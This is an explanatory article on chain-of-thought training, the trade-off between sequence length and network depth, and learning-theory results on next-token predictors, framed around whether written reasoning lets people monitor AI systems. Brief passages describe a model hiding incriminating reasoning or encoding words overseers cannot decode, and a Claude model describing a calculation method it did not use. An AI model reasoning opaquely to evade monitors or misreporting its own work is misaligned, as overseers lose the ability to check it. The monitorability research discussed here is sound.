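# Chain-of-thought training data, transparent reasoning, and the trade-off between sequence length and network depth

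## What a language model computes in its layers and what it computes in its text

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. Leading models now commonly write one before they answer a hard question or take an action, which lets them solve problems they can't solve when they have to answer immediately. People can also read the chain of thought, whereas anything the model computes without writing remains as numbers inside its neural network, which are slow to decipher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method still captured only a fraction of the computation.

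How much a language model computes in its layers and how much in its text depends on the number of layers, how they connect and what the model was trained on. Developers can move computation out of the layers and into the text by training the model on examples that contain intermediate steps. This makes the text longer, because a network that computes less in each step has to write more steps. People who want to oversee AI systems have an interest in this trade-off, provided that the text accurately shows how the model reached its answer.

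### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a small network then updates the numbers at each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces the next token. The software adds that token to the input and runs the network again. This process is called autoregressive generation.

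A forward pass does most of its arithmetic in parallel. Its depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, which is roughly proportional to the number of layers. This limits serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, but it hardly matters for many problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Extra helpers speed up an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently, but they are no use in a hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) observe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer does a vast amount of parallel work but only limited serial work unless it uses a chain of thought. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor arithmetic of early models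 partly to their fixed number of layers, which makes the network spend the same amount of computation before its first output token whether the problem is easy or difficult.

### One sum, answered at once and in steps

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use the sum 147 + 255 = 402. A person adding on paper starts at the right: 7 and 5 make 12, which gives 2 and a carry of 1; 4, 5 and the carry make 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1; 1, 2 and the carry make 4. A model that answers immediately has to write the leftmost digit first. That digit is 4 rather than 3 only because the carry from the last column causes another in the middle column, so the forward pass that produces the digit has to compute both carries before the model has written anything.

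Two of the three models in the study, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write numbers digit by digit, and they behaved as if they looked only one column ahead for a carry. That shortcut gives the correct first digit except when the middle digits add up to 9, as 4 and 5 do, in which case it is right half the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that it should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time; Gemma scored 97.1 percent and Mistral 94.6. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, which makes the match look slightly closer than it is. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, which would lower the predicted accuracy to 95 percent.

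Better evidence comes from test sets that isolate the awkward cases, where the errors did cluster, and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a value off a network's internal numbers. While the two models were producing the first digit, probes recovered the last digit of the result less than 24 percent of the time. The third model, Llama-3-8B, typically writes a three-digit number as one token, so it has to work out all of 402 in one pass. Probes recovered all three of its digits with high accuracy, which suggests that the other two models had learned a shortcut rather than simply run out of layers. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their errors don't indicate how current systems perform.

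Nye and colleagues had models write the sum out. In their format, which they called a scratchpad, 147 + 255 becomes four short lines:

| Columns still to add | Result so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 4 7 + 2 5 5 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 4 + 2 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + 2 | 0 2 | 1 |
| (none) | 4 0 2 | 0 |

Each line of a written-out sum adds two digits and a carry, all of which appear in the line above. Longer numbers need more lines, but the arithmetic in each line stays the same. Nye and colleagues trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models trained on written-out sums could add, but even the largest model trained only on questions and answers failed. On longer sums, of nine and ten digits, the answer-only models failed completely, while the others improved steadily with size.

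### The written token as the only way back down

A carry digit written in the text is more useful to the model than the same digit computed inside the network, because of where each becomes available. If tokens are arranged from left to right and layers from bottom to top, information in a forward pass moves up through the layers, and attention moves it right, from earlier tokens to later ones. In a standard transformer, it never moves down.

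Later forward passes can use the internal work done on earlier tokens, as *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* explains, but a late layer's results can reach an early layer only through a token. If the network has worked out a carry by layer 19, only layers 20 and above can use it when the model processes the next token. Once the model writes the carry down, the first layer receives it as input, and every layer is available for the next step of the calculation.

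Layer 19 is a realistic figure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on every layer of a model doing three-digit addition. Up to layer 8, the probes could barely predict the sum. Their accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100 percent from layer 19 on. The carries became readable between about layer 14 and layer 19. A probe shows that a value is present, but not that the network uses it. Still, a result that appears this late leaves few layers for any computation that depends on it.

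The same thing can happen with the meaning of a word. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) gave a Gemini model from 2025 a story in which Fred takes a day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model took the bank to be a riverbank. When it was then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues connect the lapse to an earlier finding on a smaller model, in which "bank" stayed ambiguous in the shallow layers and came to mean a riverbank only deep in the stack, where the shallow layers at later tokens could not access that meaning. The dialogue is an imperfect illustration, because the first reply contained the words "river bank", which later passes could have read. Writing a result down makes it available to the early layers but doesn't ensure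 that the network uses it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this one-way flow, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, so the text serves as the model's working memory. Much of the interest in readable reasoning depends on this conclusion. The amount of serial computation a model can do without producing text is called its opaque serial depth, which in a standard transformer is proportional to the number of layers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026).

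A model can pass only a little information through each token it writes. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses a figure of about 100,000 tokens for the vocabulary, so each token conveys at most 17 bits, far less than the list of numbers from which the model chose it. This gives developers a reason to look for ways around the bottleneck. Mozer and colleagues call written thinking a "cop out" for inferences that people make without effort, and they want networks that carry the results forward internally. Korbak and colleagues value the bottleneck because it forces the model to reason in the open, even though this also makes the reasoning inefficient.

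The word "standard" also matters more than it did a few years ago, because a looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token, which adds depth without adding layers. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in its Astra model. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, but it did disclose that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without any chain of thought than earlier models could (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

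### Asking for steps and training on steps

There are two ways to get a model to write intermediate steps. The first, prompting, changes the input but not the network. Just adding "let's think step by step" to a question improves many models' answers in mathematics. A prompt can also contain worked examples for the model to imitate. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) used sums such as 128 + 367, written out column by column with every carry.

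Training on steps changes the network's weights, usually through teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each next token from the correct earlier tokens. When it practises the third line of the sum above, it is given the correct second line, even if it would have written a different one. This splits one long problem into a series of short ones, each with its own right answer. When the model is used after training, it has to continue from its own lines, including any mistakes. If a program or another model generated the steps in the training examples, they are called synthetic CoT data.

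Nye and colleagues tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps models evaluate polynomials. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model got 8.8 percent right when it answered directly and 20.1 percent when it wrote out the terms. An 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on thousands of examples, getting 31.8 percent right when trained to answer directly and 50.7 percent when trained to write out the terms. Training on steps does not always help, however. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, a model trained to write out each program's execution line by line predicted 5 percent of the outputs correctly, compared with 10 percent for one trained to predict them directly.

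Today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good final answers and lets the chain of thought take whatever form helps to produce them. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought in this stage is largely free of direct supervision, much like the numbers inside the network. Training therefore puts less pressure on it to look good than on ordinary output, and it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. The reward also doesn't require it to stay readable.

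### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A model's written reasoning is legible if a person can understand it, and faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict specified properties of a model's behaviour from its outputs, chiefly its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a similar definition and lets the experimenter choose the property.

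A language model's text can misdescribe the computation in its layers. Anthropic's researchers looked inside a Claude model as it answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, and found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is easy to follow but does not describe what the network did. Because the model gave it after the answer, the case does not show whether steps written beforehand, on which the answer then depends, mislead in the same way.

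Faithfulness is also hard to establish, because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure legibility and what they call coverage. A text has full coverage when it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output, so a chain of thought in an unfamiliar language can have full coverage and no legibility. Davies and Bearman treat readability and faithfulness as separate conditions in a series, and add that a monitor must actually catch harmful behaviour and must do better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

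### The proposal and its premises

In July 2024 a survey on the forum LessWrong, *Whirlwind tour of chain of thought literature*, quoted comments by the researcher Bogdan Ionut Cirstea that combine these ideas into a proposal. He argued that forward passes are weak and that training on CoT data can compensate. It should therefore be "quite likely possible", especially with a large and dedicated effort, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher (a system that does research on making AI safe) from a model with "a relatively weak forward pass". Such a system would do most of its difficult thinking in text that people can read. The argument has four premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

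Depth has to remain limited. Cirstea gave an economic reason to expect this. Developers favour architectures they can train in parallel, and these tend to be capable of little in a single pass. The reports about Astra are directly relevant to this prediction about what companies will build.

Models have to be able to learn long computations from CoT data. For this, Cirstea relied on a theorem by Eran Malach, which shows that even a linear next-token predictor can in principle learn any efficient computation from sufficiently detailed steps. The theorem is about very simple predictors, not transformers. It also assumes that the detailed steps are available, and Cirstea suggested having larger models write them as training data for smaller ones.

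Longer sequences have to substitute for network depth without using too much extra compute. Cirstea wrote only that one can "probably" trade the two against each other, and whether anyone would want to depends on how much extra length is needed to replace a given amount of depth. A related trade-off exists between length and overall model size. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute per answer.

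The comments offer the least support for the final premise, that the readable text is informative. Cirstea appealed to the intuition that some people could be excellent researchers while doing all their conscious thinking in an inner monologue, and would be terrible at scheming without one. The one-way flow through the layers gives the premise some support because it forces part of any long computation into the text. But Korbak and colleagues concede that the visible part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden, and that a model could in principle use words in senses nobody else can decode. A system could therefore have limited depth, learn well from written steps and trade length for depth efficiently, yet still produce text from which its overseers learn little. Cirstea also acknowledged that developers might use intermediate steps for training and later replace them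 with a less transparent form of recurrence.

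## The proof that simple next-token predictors can learn any efficient computation

Cirstea's claim that models can learn long computations from written steps relies on a theorem from Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) about linear next-token predictors. A linear predictor converts the earlier tokens to numbers, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results to score each possible next token. It then outputs the token with the highest score. It has no attention and no hidden layers, so any serial computation has to happen in the text.

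Learning is much harder without the intermediate steps. Algorithms can learn linear rules quickly, but a single linear rule can't compute some functions of even two bits. Programs can compute far more, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no algorithm can efficiently learn every efficient program from its inputs and outputs alone. A trace, the sequence of tokens from the first intermediate step to the answer, also gives the learning algorithm the program's intermediate results. Malach's proof shows that algorithms can learn linear predictors from traces, and that linear predictors can compute a great deal when they generate intermediate steps before the answer.

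### Learning a trace one token at a time

Learning theorists call a class of rules learnable if some algorithm can find a good rule in it from a limited number of random examples. A good rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The algorithm may fail to find one with probability at most δ, since its examples might be unrepresentative. The algorithm needs m(ε, δ) examples, a number that rises as ε and δ shrink. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

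Malach adapts this definition to autoregressive prediction. Each example consists of an input x and a trace of T tokens, z₁, z₂ and so on, ending with the answer. The definition assumes that the data are realizable, meaning that some predictor in the class gets every token of every trace right. The class is autoregressively learnable if an algorithm can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor ĥ for which

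Pr[ĥ(x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≠ zₜ for some t ≤ T] ≤ ε.

A single wrong prediction makes the whole trace count as an error. But at each step, the predictor receives the correct earlier tokens, as in teacher forcing.

Theorem 3.3 shows that ordinary learnability carries over to this setting. Malach treats the predictor as T separate rules, one for each position. If an algorithm can learn the rules for any one position from m(ε, δ) examples, it can learn the whole predictor from m(ε/T, δ/T). The proof splits each trace into T ordinary problems, predicting the first token from the input, the second from the input and the first token, and so on. The same traces work for all T problems because each trace contains one example for every position.

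Suppose the traces have 100 tokens and the target is an error rate of 5 percent. The algorithm has to learn each of the 100 rules to an error rate of 0.05 percent. Even if the rules all fail on different inputs, the failures add up to no more than 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to δ. The number of examples needed usually grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the whole trace takes roughly 100 times as many examples as a single token would. Later rules also have more inputs, which raises the number further.

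In use, the predictor has to continue from its own tokens, and Theorem 3.6 shows that the error bound still holds. For all but at most a fraction ε of inputs, the trained predictor would get every token right if given the correct earlier ones. On these inputs, its first token is correct, so it predicts the second from correct text and gets that right too, and so on to the answer.

This argument works because the definition already requires whole traces to be correct, so it doesn't show that the predictor can recover from a mistake. The requirement gets harder to meet as traces get longer. A predictor that makes random mistakes at a rate of one in a thousand tokens would get a 1,000-token trace right only about 37 percent of the time.

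### XOR in two tokens

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Malach cites it as the classic function that a linear rule can't compute, a result that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous.

No linear threshold rule can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a rule with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least some threshold θ. The input 0, 0 has to give 0, so θ must be greater than 0. The inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 have to give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the rule outputs 1 for the input 1, 1, where the correct answer is 0.

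Two linear rules can do it if the first writes its result down for the second to use:

- z₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and otherwise 0
- z₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2·z₁ ≥ 1, and otherwise 0

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | z₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 2·z₁ | z₂ (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two written bits are also the binary sum of x₁ and x₂ (1 + 1 = 10). The first bit is the carry, so the method is the same as in written addition.

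The first rule must output a 0 or a 1. If it passed on the sum x₁ + x₂ instead, the second rule would only add multiples of x₁ and x₂, and the two together would equal one linear rule. Most neural networks get their non-linearity from hidden layers. Malach points out that here, always choosing the highest-scoring token supplies the non-linearity that the predictor itself lacks.

The example also shows how the trace helps learning. When an algorithm is given only the four inputs and their answers, there is no linear rule for it to learn. With the traces, it has two easy problems: predicting the third bit from the first two, and the fourth from the first three.

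### From circuits to computer programs

A linear threshold circuit extends the XOR construction to any number of steps. Each gate adds up weighted inputs, which can include the outputs of earlier gates, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Theorem 3.8 shows that if a circuit with T gates can compute a function, a linear predictor can compute it by writing T tokens.

Malach's proof orders the gates so that each comes after those it depends on, and assigns one token to each gate. When the predictor writes token t, the text already contains the input and the outputs of all earlier gates, so one linear rule is enough to compute gate t. The last token is the circuit's output. XOR needs a circuit of two gates, so it takes two tokens.

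An older result extends the proof from circuits to programs. Computer scientists model programs as Turing machines, which read and write symbols one at a time on a tape. If a machine takes time T(n) on inputs of size n, a threshold circuit can compute the same output with a number of gates polynomial in T(n).

Corollary 3.9 combines these results. For any function that a Turing machine computes in time T(n), and any distribution of inputs of size n, there is a dataset of traces, each of length polynomial in T(n), from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate the function. The learned predictor gives the right answer for all but a small fraction of inputs from that distribution. Malach constructs the dataset by running a linear predictor that already simulates the machine and recording its output.

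A polynomial number of tokens can still be large, and the number of weights grows faster than the number of tokens. For a circuit with 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, the predictor needs 1,000 different rules with about 600,000 weights in total. Malach introduced the term length complexity for the number of tokens a given problem requires.

### What the training data have to contain

The corollary guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but gives no way to build one without a program that already computes the function, because the traces record that program's intermediate results. Malach acknowledges that such long traces might be costly or even impossible to acquire.

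This weakens the more ambitious conclusions people might draw from the theorem. Malach reasons that if some computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, then simple next-token predictors could in theory achieve it too, given appropriate data. But somebody would first have to record the program's steps. For an automated alignment researcher, that would mean recording alignment research in such detail that a simple rule could derive each token from the ones before it. Cirstea suggests that larger models write the traces for smaller ones, which assumes that the larger models can already produce the necessary steps.

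Real text also fails the realizability condition. Two people who work out the same sum may write different steps, and either may make a mistake, so no rule can predict every token from the preceding text. Malach's theorem covers only predictors trained on traces that some rule in the class generates exactly. Malach explicitly leaves aside models trained on large collections of human writing and then prompted to think step by step.

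Another difference from real language models is that the predictor has separate weights for each position in the trace, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The predictor's rule for token 50 is unrelated to its rule for token 51. The input size is also fixed, so a predictor trained on 8-bit inputs has no rules for 9-bit ones.

Malach's argument that ordinary learnability carries over to traces works for any efficiently learnable class of rules, but Malach applies it only to linear ones. Even if a linear predictor can learn from certain traces, a transformer trained on them might not learn the same computation, or might compute each step differently.

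The linear predictor can store intermediate results only in the text, so its trace gives people overseeing it a complete record of how it reached the answer. They may still be unable to understand the record, since it consists of the outputs of logic gates, possibly thousands of unlabeled zeros and ones. The proof doesn't require the steps to resemble an explanation a person would give.

### Experiments with stories and multiplication

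Malach also trained two simple networks to test how well they would perform in practice. The larger models in the comparisons date from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest, but they help separate the effect of the training data from that of the architecture.

The first network was a linear model with about 162 million parameters. Malach trained it on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of short stories in simple words, and let it use up to 64 tokens of context. It was not quite the predictor in the theorem because it used the same tables at every position to convert tokens to numbers and back. GPT-4 graded its continuations of 50 story openings on a scale from 1 to 10:

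| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 162 million parameters | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Transformer, 1 million parameters | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Transformer, 33 million parameters | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Much of the linear model's text was grammatical, but the stories tended to become incoherent. In one, Alice is tired and decides to take a nap, then "put a blanket on the ground and started to cry". Malach takes the results as evidence that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from a particular architecture. The linear model did surprisingly well for something so simple, but it had about 160 times as many parameters as the smaller transformer and scored slightly worse in every category, so the architecture made a considerable difference to efficiency.

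The second network learned to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had 775 million parameters and no attention. Its hidden layers were non-linear, so the theorem about linear predictors does not cover it. Its training traces spelled out the whole calculation. For 1394 × 8618, the trace splits both numbers into ones, tens, hundreds and thousands, lists the 16 products of their parts, works out each product and adds them to get 12,013,492.

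On 1,000 pairs of numbers not in its training data, the network got 96.9 percent of the answers exactly right, the same score as Goat, a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had fine-tuned for arithmetic. GPT-4 got 5.3 percent right at the time.

However, Malach's traces contained more intermediate steps than Goat's. Malach's network also had special tokens for pairs of digits, such as 3×5, so it could learn each product as a simple lookup. The training set contained three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, so the test pairs were new but closely resembled ones the network had trained on. Malach did not test longer numbers.

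Malach also trained a transformer with 70 million parameters on the same kind of traces, which got only 72 percent of the individual digits right, compared with 99.5 percent for the attention-free network. Malach suggests that a larger transformer might catch up but would need far more computing power. Because the transformer had less than a tenth as many parameters, the comparison can't show whether attention helps or hurts at this task. The attention-free network's own score is stronger evidence, because it shows that detailed traces enabled a network with only a few layers to learn a calculation that the best general-purpose models of the day usually got wrong.

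### An earlier proof for recurrent networks

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved before Malach that written steps make every efficient computation learnable. Its proof is for a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and passes a list of hidden numbers from each step to the next. If the training data include the intermediate results, ordinary gradient-based training can teach a sufficiently wide network any function that a program can compute in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of examples and training updates.

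They combined this with known results about what cannot be learned without the intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are functions that their network can learn from traces, but on which any polynomial-time algorithm given only inputs and answers does hardly better than guessing.

The proof needs small steps, each depending on only a few earlier results, because the amount of training it requires grows exponentially with the number of results a step depends on. Wies and colleagues add up the error rates of the individual steps to bound the mistakes that accumulate when the network continues from its own output, as Malach later did.

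Wies and colleagues then tried the method on a transformer, which their proof does not cover. The task was parity, the extension of XOR to many bits. The model had to decide whether a fixed but unknown half of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The written steps gave the parity of two relevant bits at a time, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time, easily learned the 32-bit version when its training data included these steps. Without the steps, it learned nothing in more than 2 million training updates.

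Unlike this earlier proof, Malach's uses no hidden state, so only the text connects one step to the next. But it gives up the recurrent network's advantage of using the same weights at every step.

### One rule for every step

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, regard the separate weights as the major deficiency of Malach's approach. The number of examples needed to learn a different rule for each position grows in proportion to the length of the trace, whatever algorithm is used. They therefore study a single fixed rule that generates every token, as a language model does. They compare training on whole traces with training on only the inputs and final answers, and judge both by whether the final answer is right.

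The VC dimension of a class of rules measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign zeros and ones in every possible combination. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

| | Final answers only | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for rules of VC dimension D and traces of length T | up to D × T | D × log T |
| Computing time for linear threshold rules | not polynomial, under a cryptographic assumption | polynomial |

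Training on whole traces takes fewer examples than training on final answers alone because whole traces let the algorithm rule out more. With whole traces, m examples of length T amount to m × T next-token examples for the same rule, and the extra factor of T enters the bound only through its logarithm. With final answers alone, the hidden tokens between a question and its answer could be any of about 2ᵀ sequences, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to T. For traces of 1,000 tokens, the factor in the bound is about 10 with whole traces and up to 1,000 with final answers alone.

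For linear threshold rules, the more important benefit of traces is that they save computing time. If such a rule reads the last d tokens, about d² examples are enough to learn it even without traces, however long the hidden computation is. But Joshi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the rule in polynomial time without traces, assuming that certain circuits are hard to learn, which follows for instance from the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. With traces, every token in them gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all.

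Using the same rule throughout makes it harder to write out a circuit, because each gate can no longer have its own weights. In Joshi and colleagues' construction, the trace length can grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. For a circuit of 100 gates in two layers with 100 input bits, Malach's predictor writes 100 tokens, while the upper bound for Joshi and colleagues' construction is about a million.

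*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed the dependence on depth. It proved that one artificial neuron, applied repeatedly with the same weights, can efficiently simulate circuits of any depth and therefore any polynomial-time Turing machine. An algorithm can also learn the neuron's weights efficiently from complete traces. The traces are still longer than one token per gate, and it is an open question whether a simple extension of the neuron could shorten them to that length. The paper also concludes that the quality of a trace depends on the predictor that learns from it, because the steps need to expose computations that this predictor can represent and learn.

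Joshi and colleagues designed a class of rules for which the number of training examples depends on the length of a program but not on its running time. Each token in a trace records one step of a Turing machine: the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape. To generate the next token, the predictor works out the machine's current position from its past moves, looks up the last symbol written there and finds the next step in a table. A machine with 50 states has a table of 150 entries, and learning from traces fills them in from the recorded steps. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of states, however long the machine runs.

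The lookup is a form of attention, because it searches the earlier tokens for the matching position and copies the symbol there. Joshi and colleagues argue that attention arises naturally when one compact rule has to direct a long computation. A linear threshold rule that reads only the last d tokens can't carry out a computation that needs more than d bits of memory, so it needs more weights when the computation needs more memory. This qualifies Malach's conclusion about architecture, because although very simple predictors can learn any efficient computation, a predictor with attention can learn some computations from far fewer examples.

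### Trace length and the number of examples

Until 2026, it was an open question whether the number of examples has to grow at all with the length of the trace. This has some practical interest because reasoning traces have been getting an estimated five times longer each year.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved in April that the number of training examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the traces if the traces are available and the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. Their general bound contains another factor that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension, although they avoided it for linear predictors. When only final answers are available for training, they found that the number of examples can stay constant as the traces get longer, grow in proportion to their length or follow almost any pattern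 in between, depending on the class of rules.

In July, Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, established the best possible general bound. To reproduce whole traces with an error rate of at most ε, an algorithm needs a number of examples of the order of

(D + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where D is the DS dimension of the next-token rules, which extends the VC dimension to more than two possible tokens. The length of the trace does not appear in the formula. It holds for traces of fixed length and for those that end with a stop token, and it is the same as the formula for predicting a single token. No general bound can be lower, because a trace may consist of only one token.

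This is surprising because one wrong token still makes the whole trace count as an error, and a longer trace has more tokens to get wrong. But the tokens all come from the same rule, so a longer trace doesn't add anything new to learn. Li found cases in which the complete traces have a higher DS dimension than the rule that generates them, so Li had to introduce a different measure of complexity that does not increase with the length of the trace.

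Li's result concerns how many examples are enough in principle. The algorithm behind it is impractical because, for every new prompt, it has to build a graph of all the traces that the rules could generate on that prompt and the training prompts. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) found a much simpler method, described in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. Their method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data, each of which has to reproduce every trace in its sample, and then chooses each token by majority vote. Individual predictors can make mistakes as long as most of them are right at each step.

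With two possible tokens, this method needs at most a constant factor more examples than Li's. A larger vocabulary may multiply the number needed by the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The number of predictors depends only weakly on trace length, and 21 are enough for traces of 10,000 tokens and a failure probability of 1 percent. Training a single predictor to fit all the traces is closer to normal practice, but the number of examples it needs can still grow with the logarithm of trace length. Altabaa and colleagues show that the group of predictors can also generate traces for new prompts, and that a single predictor can learn from those traces to replace the group.

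All these bounds keep Malach's assumption that some rule in the class generates every trace exactly. Altabaa and colleagues cite work showing that when no available model fits the data, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best model must grow with sequence length for a broad family of training objectives, although the result depends on how one measures error. They also cite evidence that teacher forcing can fail on simple planning tasks. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to extend their theory to data that no rule fits. They also don't cover transfer from text unrelated to the task, which accounts for much of the practical usefulness of large language models.

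## How many written steps a problem needs

Longer traces don't necessarily require more training examples, but somebody has to produce every intermediate step in the training data, and the trained model has to write out the steps for each new question. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, note that the computation required grows faster than the length of the text, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Malach therefore counts length complexity as a separate resource needed for learning, alongside data and computing time.

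Its formal definition involves a class of predictors H and a class of target functions F. H computes F with length complexity T if T is the smallest number such that, for every function f in F, some predictor h in H satisfies

h⁽ᵀ⁾(x) = f(x) for every input x.

Here h⁽ᵀ⁾(x) is the T-th token that h generates when it starts from x and continues from its own output. The answer counts as one of the T tokens, so linear predictors compute XOR with length complexity 2. A looser definition allows wrong answers on a fraction ε of inputs.

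### Finding the bits that matter

Malach's main example is the parity task that Wies and colleagues used, except that the relevant bits can be any subset of the n input bits, not just half of them. If the first and third bits are the relevant ones, the input 1011 gives 0 because those bits contain an even number of ones. A learner that sees only inputs and answers has to find the right subset among 2ⁿ possibilities.

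Gradient-based training improves a guess little by little, which doesn't work here because a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ by a single bit. The gradient is an average over examples and contains almost no information about which bits matter. Malach cites proofs that variants of gradient descent need on the order of 2ⁿ steps. The same is true of statistical query algorithms, a larger family of methods that learn only from averages over the data. Algebra can do better if the data contain no errors, because each example then gives one linear equation modulo 2, and solving slightly more than n of these equations usually identifies the subset.

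With traces, linear predictors can learn parity using O(log n) tokens, which Malach derives from a 1961 result about threshold circuits. One method is to write the number of ones among the relevant bits in binary, starting with the most significant digit. Suppose all 16 bits of an input are relevant and 11 of them are ones. The predictor writes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, because 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, and the last digit is the parity. A linear rule can choose each digit by subtracting the value of the digits already written from the number of ones and checking whether the remainder is at least the power of two that the digit represents.

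Writing the total in binary takes 5 tokens for 16 bits and 20 for a million, while the earlier method of Wies and colleagues needs a number of tokens proportional to n. The binary digits also make the relevant bits easier to find. A relevant bit that is 1 makes a large total more likely, so averages over the data now reveal which bits matter.

### A tree of smaller parities

Malach also studies predictors in which each token is the parity of at most k earlier bits from the input or the trace. These predictors can compute a large parity as a tree. With 16 relevant bits and k = 2, this takes 15 tokens: 8 give the parities of pairs of bits, 4 combine those results in pairs, 2 combine the results again, and 1 gives the answer. With k = 4, it takes 5 tokens, since four tokens cover four bits each and a fifth combines them.

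By Theorem 3.12, the length complexity is Θ(n/k), meaning it grows in proportion to n/k. The tree shows that this many tokens are enough. Far fewer would not be enough, because the parity depends on all n input bits, and T tokens can depend on at most kT of them, since each token brings in at most k new ones.

A larger k shortens the trace but makes each token harder to learn, because there are more subsets to choose from. Their number grows roughly as (n/k)ᵏ when k is much smaller than n. The estimate fails for large k: at k = n it gives 1, although there are 2ⁿ subsets. The exact figures for 16 bits are:

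| Most bits per token (k) | Tokens written | Possible subsets for the first token | Possible subsets, added up over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 137 | 4,295 |
| 4 | 5 | 2,517 | 21,011 |
| 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

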